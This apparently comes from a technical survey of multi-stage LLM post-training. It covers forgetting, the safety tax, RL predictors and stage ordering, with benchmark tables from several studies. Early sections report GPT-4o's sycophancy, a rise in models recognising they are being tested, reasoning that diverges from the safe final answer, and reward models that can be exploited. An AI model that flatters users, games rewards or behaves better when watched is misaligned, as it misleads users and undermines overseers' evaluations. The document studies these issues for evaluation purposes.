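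It isn't clear how well the model distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones outside mathematics. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100% on them. To measure this, the study assistant's developers would need to include answerable chemistry questions in the same test.

### Sycophancy and awareness of being tested

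In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, the update added reward signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

This is interference between objectives rather than forgetting of an earlier stage, because the old signal was still present but had less relative weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the ratings have more than 60% of the main signal's weight. This can happen even if neither signal is faulty, so testing each one separately may not reveal the problem.

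In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run focused on capabilities. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Whether the increase is an example of lost safety training depends on the starting checkpoint. If the checkpoint had no safety training of this kind, there was none to lose, and the increase is a new behaviour that came with capability training. Even if the checkpoint had such training, awareness of a test is not the same as misbehaviour, so the developers would also need to measure the model's conduct.

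A model that recognises tests more often may behave better in them than it does with users. A stable refusal rate would then be weaker evidence that its safety behaviour has survived later capability training.

### The safety tax

One response is to leave safety training until last, so that no later stage can damage it. But safety training can then damage the model's capabilities, a loss that Huang and colleagues call the safety tax. They fine-tuned s1.1 for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples, using either SafeChain examples, which contain long reasoning about the request, or DirectRefusal examples, which contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three benchmarks, in percent.

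| Checkpoint | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Part of this decline may be a change in default behaviour, because the examples teach the model to think briefly, which usually leads to failure on competition problems. Getting the model to think for longer would show how much of its reasoning ability remains.

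Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other, but their results vary a lot. For DeepSeek's distilled model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA by only one point, which they suggest is because the data came from a related DeepSeek model. It also did less for safety, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

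These experiments used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, five times the common rate for SFT, which may have made the losses larger. The effect of example length is also unclear. The shortest examples did the most damage in these experiments, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

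Newer methods try to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training by changing the data or the updates. RealSafe-R1 uses filtered safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model. During safety training, RPSA freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. Before any safety RL, Zhang, Chen and colleagues train the model only to judge whether its own answers are safe. They report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks than with ordinary safety SFT, and competitive reasoning scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods it covered reduced the loss of reasoning ability but left a small one.

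Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated it. They train on safety and reasoning data together and compare the two gradients at each step. If the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

If the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, which has 80% of the original length. A training step that uses it no longer raises the reasoning loss to first order. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

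The guarantee is narrower than the claim because it covers only first-order effects and only the reasoning examples used to calculate $g_r$. Curvature can still cause harm over many steps. The method deliberately keeps the examples that conflict least with safety training, which preserves more of the safety gradient but leaves out the examples that safety training is most likely to harm. A developer who uses this method should test reasoning on problems like those it discarded.

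### What to retest after the last stage

Developers should test the checkpoint they intend to release, in the chat format and with the reasoning settings that users will get. A safety score from before the last training stage is weak evidence of how safely that checkpoint behaves, even if the stage trained the model only on equations.

Refusal tests need enough harmful requests in each category to detect a loss confined to that category. A set of 40 prompts, the smallest that Cho and colleagues used, gives a standard error of about 3.4 points when the true rate is 5%. A model that breaks no rules in 48 attempts could still have a true violation rate of about 6%. The same test should include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything.

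The final answer and the reasoning need separate scores if users can see the reasoning, because one can be safe when the other is unsafe. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in about a quarter of two distilled DeepSeek models' responses to harmful requests. They call it deceptive alignment and attribute it to RL that rewards only the final answer. Both the label and the explanation are doubtful, since a mismatch doesn't show an intention to deceive, and DeepSeek's distilled models learned to reason through SFT.

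To test the study assistant's honesty, developers should give it answerable and unanswerable questions in mathematics and chemistry, as well as conversations in which users confidently insist on a wrong answer. If the assistant can use tools, the test should also include tasks where breaking a stated limit would produce a better result. When safety training is the last stage, developers also need to retest the equations and the longest reasoning problems. If they then train further to recover something the model lost, they need to run both sets of tests again on the new checkpoint.

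## How earlier stages limit or help later ones

A model's weights at the end of one fine-tuning stage affect how much it can learn in the next stage and how well it keeps its abilities afterwards. Test scores from the end of a stage predict both poorly.

### Reinforcement learning needs some correct responses

RL with a checker makes correct responses more likely, but only if the model samples some. Suppose the study assistant solves a certain kind of equation once in 1,000 attempts, and the developers sample 16 responses each time the prompt comes up. The chance that all 16 are wrong is

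$$(1-0.001)^{16} \approx 0.984.$$

When every response to a prompt earns 0, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model solves a prompt once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 responses per visit. Only about one visit in 63 would include a correct response. If a short SFT stage on worked solutions first raised the success rate to 1 in 20, 56% of visits would include one. Getting the same effect by sampling alone would take about 820 responses per visit. Preference training can also help, as RLHF did before the mathematics stage in Nemotron-Cascade.

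The limit isn't absolute. Practice on easier prompts can raise the success rate on harder ones, and partial credit can help a model that never gets the whole answer right, as it probably did in the jigsaw experiments. Researchers also disagree about how far RL can take a model. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) cite one group arguing that GRPO mostly makes occasional successes reliable, and another arguing that long training can find solutions the original model could not.

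Average accuracy doesn't show how many prompts RL can use. A checkpoint that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has 10% accuracy, but it gives GRPO no learning signal. If a checkpoint instead solves every problem 10% of the time, its accuracy is the same, but 81% of its groups of 16 responses contain a correct one.

A measure called pass@k separates them. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. At $k = 64$ it is 10% for the first checkpoint and 99.9% for the second. To estimate it for a problem, developers sample $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

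$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 4 correct responses out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 69%.

### When a high SFT score is misleading

Kang and colleagues tested whether the best model after SFT is also the best after RL. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on mathematics, using many versions of SFT followed by GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments used more than a million GPU hours.

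Longer SFT often raised a model's score after SFT without raising its score after RL. Mistral scored higher after eight epochs of SFT than after two epochs on the same examples, but was visibly worse after RL. Repeated SFT raised Qwen's accuracy well above the base model's, but the result after RL got worse. The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions improved the SFT score fastest, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but these models gained less from RL and ended up scoring lower than models trained on a random selection.

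This doesn't mean less SFT is always better. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

The team then looked for better predictors. The table gives rank correlations with the final result, where 1 means the predictor ranked all the checkpoints correctly. "Settings" means only the number of examples and epochs varied, and "data" means the selection of examples varied.

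| Measured after SFT | Llama, settings | Mistral, settings | Llama, data | Mistral, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT is a fair guide to gains from RL, but pass@64 is clearly better. Held-out loss predicts these gains only for checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, because datasets differ in how predictable they are. Khan and colleagues found that this loss does not predict forgetting, so it is not useful for protecting old abilities.

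A common explanation is that long SFT narrows the range of solutions a model tries, which leaves fewer for RL to reinforce. Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but they didn't measure the variety of solutions directly, and overfitting could also explain some of the pattern. They ran RL at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result, so a single run may do worse. The evidence also covers only mathematics and GRPO.

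Published advice conflicts on whether to do SFT before RL at all. According to Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek calls an initial SFT stage necessary in its R1 report, while Meta warns in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain RL. Both can be right, because a model that almost never succeeds at the task needs SFT, while one that already succeeds fairly often in several ways may lose more from it than it gains.

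### Long pretraining and fragile models

Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, however, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens. This brought it down to the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

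Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss is only 2% or 3%. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller one, so the effect might still appear with more pretraining.

To find the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. Models pretrained for longer were damaged more by the same amount of noise, and also by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Eventually the added fragility outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning could delay this point, but sometimes the model then learned less of the new task.

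They also derived the effect for a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. With noise of size $\gamma$ in weight matrices of size $d \times d$, learning the $n$-th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the loss of the perturbed network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. A late feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss of the network without noise by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, but it raises the loss after the noise by at least 0.06. Noise can damage each new feature, and for weak features this damage outweighs the benefit of learning them.

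In the OLMo-1B comparison, the later checkpoints had seen more tokens but had also trained at a lower learning rate, because developers usually lower the rate during pretraining. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate causes the model's fragility. In theory, gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ keeps the largest curvature of the loss near $2/\eta$. Lowering the rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ would raise this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, and the same change to the weights does more harm where the curvature is higher.

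They checked this on public checkpoints, including two models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. The estimated curvature stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of the two, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This is good evidence that token count isn't the only cause, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. Learning rate alone also doesn't easily explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished at a learning rate of zero but were still more fragile if they had trained for longer. The longer runs did spend more steps at low rates, so the two explanations may be compatible.

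Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a causal link in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, because they changed the pretraining itself. In models with 60 million parameters, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting in fine-tuning. Higher peak rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for not lowering the rate at all.

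Watts and colleagues also tried a method that looks for flat regions of the loss directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

so the weights have to work well even after the worst small disturbance $\epsilon$. In practice, each training step first moves the weights uphill, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which roughly doubles the cost. The team also took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had already been through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it had forgotten 31% less than a version that got the extra 50 billion tokens with the standard recipe.

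Most post-training teams can't redo pretraining. But if a model's developers have published a checkpoint from before the learning rate decayed, it is worth fine-tuning both that checkpoint and the final model and comparing the results, even though the earlier one looks weaker.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of elasticity, that further training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and compares the datasets to springs of different stiffness. Its theorem covers a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and an even smaller new dataset $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model's fit to $D_2$ worsens faster than its fit to $D_1$, by a factor of roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$. For example, if there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the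 alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast.

The theorem accounts for differences in dataset size but not for the order of training. It assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, whose probabilities average the datasets in proportion to their size. If pretraining text contained 999 helpful answers to some type of request for every refusal in the alignment data, this model would refuse 0.1% of the time. A real assistant trained on the refusals last refuses almost every time, so the theorem describes a very different model from the ones developers release.

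In one set of experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on responses written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But the two losses were measured on different texts, and some texts are easier for any model to predict. The later checkpoint had also passed through the earlier state, so it may have relearned it quickly, as the old networks did in the "savings" experiments.

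In another set of experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated this with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe data started out safer but became unsafe faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour and resisting further change.

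Unequal volumes can't easily explain this, because more safe data should have protected the models better. The form of the SFT loss is a simpler explanation for part of it. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. If a very safe model gives an unsafe token a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. Once the probability reaches 80%, it is only 0.2. SFT on opposing data should therefore produce a fast fall that levels off, whatever the model learned in pretraining. This doesn't explain why the safest models ended up worst. Perhaps longer training on safe data had made them more fragile, as longer pretraining does.

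Ji and colleagues also found that the initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The second result fits elasticity and the curvature explanation equally well.

All these tests used data that opposed the earlier post-training, so they show that a little of such data can quickly reverse it, but not that models drift back towards pretraining by themselves. A better test would fine-tune an aligned model on something neutral, such as chemistry texts, and measure whether its responses become more like the pretrained model's or merely less like the aligned model's.

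### Showing the model post-training data early

Developers who control pretraining can prepare a model for later stages by including some of the post-training data in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (ICML, 2026). They pretrained models on web text, post-trained them to acquire an ability, then fine-tuned them on something else and measured how much of the ability was left.

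The models had 135 million and 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 10 and 20 billion tokens. They were post-trained on either texts about music or FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. For the downstream task, the models post-trained on music were then trained on chemistry texts or instructions, and those post-trained on instructions were trained on chemistry or music texts.

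Let $\theta_{\text{post}}$ be the checkpoint after post-training and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the one after the final fine-tuning. The study compares two losses on held-out post-training data:

$$L_{\text{im}} = L(\theta_{\text{post}}; D_{\text{post}}), \qquad L_{\text{ret}} = L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; D_{\text{post}}).$$

The immediate loss $L_{\text{im}}$ is what a developer would normally look at before passing the model on. The retained loss $L_{\text{ret}}$ measures what survived.

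In the central experiment, Feng and colleagues pretrained models with different amounts of the music data, from none to one full pass, then post-trained each model on music until it stopped improving. Right after post-training, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had clearly lower loss on music.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so a second experiment held the total fixed. Each model saw the music data exactly once, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving data into pretraining raised the immediate loss but lowered the retained loss. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also describe the retained loss as falling consistently as more data moved into pretraining. An intermediate split therefore seems to be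 a compromise between the two losses rather than the best choice for retention alone.

The benefit held across a wide range of training settings. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old ability and learning the new task in all four sequences. At 1 billion parameters, it did so for music and for Tülu 3, a modern instruction dataset that includes chat, code and safety examples. It made no noticeable difference to that trade-off for FLAN, although the models kept more of their general ability. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, added to the benefit at both sizes when used in post-training.

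Their theory explains why such a small change might matter. In a two-layer linear network, the strength of a feature is a product of two weights, $s = w_1 w_2$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = w_2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}.$$

If both of a feature's weights are zero, training can't change either of them. So if pretraining never starts to build a feature that is useful only for music, that feature stays at zero in post-training. The network then has to learn music by changing features that it also uses for other text, and the next stage changes them again. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data is about music, a music feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$ in pretraining. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 2$ this is 0.06, so a network that learns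 every feature stronger than 0.05 learns the music feature in pretraining. Fine-tuning on chemistry then doesn't change that feature, because chemistry texts don't use it.

In real networks, weights are rarely exactly zero and fine-tuning can build new features, so this is an illustration more than a proof. An experiment on a larger model provides some support. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry and measured forgetting on 50,000 of its SFT examples. The model forgot less on examples that the pretrained model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, forgetting was about a quarter as large on those the pretrained model had predicted well as on those it had predicted poorly.

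All the final stages in the study were SFT, so it isn't known whether early exposure also protects an ability from RL or DPO. The main measure was loss on similar text, which may not reflect behaviour such as refusals. A team that starts from someone else's pretrained model can't use the method directly, and it's an open question whether a short period of extra pretraining would work as well.

### Choosing the checkpoint to pass on

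The best checkpoint depends on what comes next. Suppose the study assistant's developers have two SFT checkpoints. One solves 52% of equations on the first attempt and 60% within 64 attempts, while the other solves 46% on the first attempt and 81% within 64. The first is better for release, but the second is probably the better starting point for RLVR.

Measuring this takes fairly little compute. Sampling 256 responses to each of 500 problems takes 128,000 responses, while each of Kang and colleagues' RL runs took up to five days. The problems need free-form answers, because a model that guesses on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. Developers should also count how many of their planned RL prompts get both right and wrong responses in a group of the planned size, since GRPO learns only from those.

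Developers need a trial run to judge how well each candidate will retain its older abilities. They can fine-tune it briefly on data like the next stage's and then repeat the tests for those abilities. In one of Feng and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter sequences, the ranking of the training recipes was clear after 6% of the final fine-tuning and didn't change afterward. A short trial may therefore be enough when the next stage is SFT. It is less useful for predicting the gains from RL, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first doesn't always finish highest.

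A checkpoint's pass@64 on equations also doesn't measure whether it still refuses to help with nerve agents, and training it with a mathematics reward won't restore refusals it has lost. Every candidate checkpoint therefore has to pass the safety tests before that training starts.

In many companies, different teams run SFT and RL, and each tries to improve its own scores. If the SFT team hands over only its highest-scoring checkpoint, it may discard the one that RL could have improved most. It would do better to hand over several checkpoints, with the pass@64 and trial results for each.

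## Choosing the order of stages

Each fine-tuning stage can damage skills the model learned earlier, so the skill it learns first is exposed to the most stages. If one of two stages does more damage to the other's results, developers can reduce the total damage by running that stage first. Wang and colleagues published the most detailed public record of such a sequence, with scores for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade measured after every stage.

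### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

The table shows scores, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly (non-thinking mode) or reason first (thinking mode). The model went through five RL stages after SFT, and each column gives its scores at the end of one stage.

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering (final) |
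|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (quality of open-ended responses) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (less familiar checkable instructions) | 21.2 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
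| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

RLHF raised the ArenaHard score by 20.1 points and lowered the IFEval score by 20.7. Another language model judges the responses on ArenaHard, while a program checks whether IFEval responses follow instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RLHF prompts that resembled IFEval's and to a reward model that favoured qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. For example, a fuller answer may please a reader but exceed the word limit.

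The instruction-following stage had the opposite problem. Its checker gave full reward to a badly written summary as long as it stayed under 300 words, which lowered ArenaHard scores in early experiments. For this model, the team limited the drop by running the stage only in non-thinking mode. For models that always reason, they added the reward model's score to the reward. IFEval rose by 40.3 points, while ArenaHard fell by only 2.1. The table gives IFEval scores for non-thinking mode, but the skill carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3.

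The model gained 6.7 points on AIME 2025 in the mathematics stage and lost 1.8 over the next two stages. Its LiveCodeBench score rose 14.4 points overall; RLHF raised it by 10.5 points and the code stage by only 4.1. The software engineering stage raised its SWE-bench score by 5.6 points and lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 0.4. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small declines in the last three stages to evaluation noise and the choice of checkpoint. That is plausible for AIME, which has only 30 problems.

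They conclude that later stages rarely degrade earlier results, which is mostly right, since every benchmark in the table ended above its SFT score. But a few losses lasted. In all three models they trained, ArenaHard peaked right after RLHF and ended 2.2 to 4.1 points lower. They also write that later stages fully recover most of the other losses from the instruction-following stage, but MMLU-Pro recovered only partly, falling from 77.8 to 74.5 in that stage and ending at 75.7. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, so the remaining 2.1-point loss is too large to be sampling noise.

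### Four reasons to expect little forgetting

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why a sequence of RL stages should resist forgetting:

1. The model writes its own training responses, so old behaviour that still earns reward keeps appearing. In SFT, old examples disappear unless developers replay them.
2. RL maximises a reward instead of fitting exact target texts, so knowledge that still helps to earn reward tends to persist.
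3. The rewards mostly agree, because less repetition and fewer errors help in every domain. Forgetting can still happen when two rewards conflict sharply, especially on similar prompts.
4. The team kept the prompts of different stages apart and ordered the stages from general to specialised, so that generic behaviour wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

They argue for the first two reasons but don't test them, which would have required a comparable sequence of SFT stages. The experiments in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* support the first reason. However, the model samples old behaviour only on the current stage's prompts, so a mathematics run never reinforces refusals. The second reason has a similar weakness, since a skill that doesn't affect the current reward can drift.

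The stage-by-stage scores are decent evidence for the third reason and its exception. Mathematics and code barely harmed each other, but human preference and strict instruction following conflicted badly.

Wang and colleagues partly tested the fourth reason. Leaving mathematics prompts in RLHF lowered the AIME score in an early run. Reversing the order of the RLHF and instruction-following stages gave "much worse results", but they don't report the scores for that order, so it's unclear which skill got worse or whether more careful settings would have fixed the problem.

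### RLHF before mathematics

An early version of the pipeline ran mathematics and code first, then RLHF and instruction following. The team moved RLHF to the front after finding that a checkpoint trained with RLHF was already better at mathematics and needed far fewer steps of mathematics training.

Running RLHF before the mathematics stage probably helps because it shortens responses. On AIME problems, small and medium SFT checkpoints ran out of tokens in 15–20% of attempts, even with a limit of 32,000. RLHF capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave unfinished reasoning a low score, so the model learned to write shorter responses. More of its attempts in the mathematics stage could then reach an answer and earn a reward. This reason for putting RLHF first mostly doesn't apply if a model's SFT responses are already concise.

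The evidence that running RLHF first improves the final mathematics score is weaker than the evidence that it saves time. Wang and colleagues give no side-by-side scores for the two orders, but they report that their mathematics recipe brought five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints to around 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. The starting checkpoint may therefore affect how long the mathematics stage takes more than the score it reaches.

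The benefit also depends on the reward model. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave an AIME 2025 score about 3% higher than RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller reward model tended to make the assistant's responses longer, whereas the mathematics stage needs shorter ones.

The position of the instruction-following stage mattered less for mathematics, where training gave very similar results whether it started from the RLHF checkpoint or from the one after instruction following. Wang and colleagues still put instruction following first because it shortened the model's reasoning and made its outputs less varied, and the later mathematics and code stages restored the variety by sampling at a higher temperature.

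### The opposite order in Nemotron-Cascade 2

In March 2026, an NVIDIA team with some of the same members published a successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It put instruction following before RLHF, the order that the first report had found much worse. Instruction following came straight after SFT, followed by a joint stage on science questions, tool use and structured output. A distillation stage then recovered lost abilities before RLHF. Training on long documents, code and software engineering followed RLHF.

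They give two reasons for training instruction following before RLHF. First, instruction-following training can harm the qualities that people prefer, and RLHF could then restore them, since their version of it had a negligible effect on instruction following. Second, an early instruction-following stage produced a good teacher for distillation. More generally, they argue that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves.

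Much else had changed between the two models:

| | Nemotron-Cascade, 8B | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token |
| SFT | Two stages, examples up to 32,000 tokens | One stage, sequences up to 256,000 tokens, newer teacher models, more tool use |
| Reward model | 72 billion parameters, scores each response separately | 235 billion parameters, reasons about two responses before scoring them |
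| Mode in instruction following | Non-thinking | Thinking |
| Mode in RLHF | Half thinking, half non-thinking | Thinking |
| KL coefficient in RLHF | 0 | 0.03 |
| Length of RLHF | About 800 steps of 1,024 responses | About 30 steps of 2,048 responses |

Several of these changes should make RLHF less harmful. The first team had already suggested that a large generative reward model, one that writes out its reasoning, might respect strict instructions better. Yang and colleagues found that RLHF in both modes slightly raised scores on some benchmarks but greatly weakened instruction following, which they couldn't fully recover. They added the KL penalty to protect other abilities and used it in no other RL stage.

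The length of the RLHF stage may matter as much as any of these. RLHF used about 820,000 responses for the first model and about 61,000 for the second. Distillation had also already taught the second model much of what people prefer, so RLHF had less left to change. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell from the two reports which one made the new order work.

The evidence that RLHF did little harm is also thin. The second model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the instruction-following stage and 82.9% at the end, but the joint stage in between also raised the score, so RLHF may have lowered it by more than 0.2 points. IFBench could also be the wrong test. In the first model, RLHF raised the IFBench score slightly while the IFEval score fell sharply, and the main results for the second model don't include IFEval. On the other hand, the second model's IFBench score had much more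 room to fall than the first model's, which was only 21%, and it still barely fell.

### RLHF at the end

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a third arrangement in *Rufus-Air*. They started from a pretrained model with 106 billion parameters and ran SFT, then RL on reasoning, code, instruction following, general tool use, software engineering and web search, and finally RLHF.

They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model can exploit the reward. Reasoning comes first because a program that checks mathematical answers is hard to exploit, and RLHF comes last because a judge of open-ended writing is easier to exploit. Instruction following also uses a language model as a judge for some prompts, but they placed it early because they saw little room to exploit that judge.

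Running RLHF last means that no later stage can build on any bad habits the model learns from it, but also that no later stage can correct them. Chang and colleagues say that this order shortens the time that an exploitable reward is under optimization pressure, but an RLHF stage of a given length applies the same pressure wherever it comes in the sequence.

They acknowledge that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, but most gains survived in their results. IFBench was 77.8% after the instruction-following stage and 76.9% at the end, while IFEval rose from 94.5% to 95.4%. SWE-bench fell from 67.8% to 65.6% after the software engineering stage. RLHF clearly had an effect, raising the model's win rate in creative writing comparisons from 38.6% to 53.0%, but it did far less damage than it did to IFEval in Nemotron-Cascade.

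The reasoning stage raised the GPQA science score from 68.2% to 73.5%, but the score was 67.9% at the end of the code stage. If the team measured both scores in the same way, the code stage erased the whole gain. The score recovered to 71.1% after instruction following and 75.6% by the end. The main stage-by-stage table omits the drop because it gives each checkpoint's scores mostly on the benchmarks that the surrounding stages target.

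### A sequence with severe forgetting

RL stages can also destroy most of what a model learned in earlier stages. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model in four stages: mathematics, web search, customer service for online shops, and instruction following. The search and shopping stages began with some SFT to teach the model the tool-use format, then continued with RL.

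| Benchmark | Pretrained | Mathematics | Search | Shopping | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 6.5 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| NQ (questions answered by searching) | 13.3 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Shop customer service | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| IFEval | 46.0 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 84.8 |

The shopping stage cut the search score by more than two thirds and returned the mathematics score to the pretrained model's level. Instruction-following training then recovered more than half of the lost search performance, but much less of the lost mathematics performance. Because this training included no search examples, the model had probably kept much of its search ability and stopped using it properly.

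This is strong evidence against relying on RL alone to prevent forgetting, though the SFT part of the shopping stage may have caused much of the harm. The search stage also included SFT and hardly affected mathematics, so SFT can't fully explain the harm.

The results suggest that shopping should come before mathematics and search, but the team kept one fixed order to imitate a realistic pipeline. They put search first because it needs a single tool, while the shopping tasks need up to fifteen. Minimising damage can therefore conflict with teaching simple skills before complicated ones, and only a trial can show which matters more.

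Some developers accept such losses and try to reverse them at the end. According to the same study, the GLM-5 pipeline finishes with a distillation stage for this purpose.

### Experiments that changed the order

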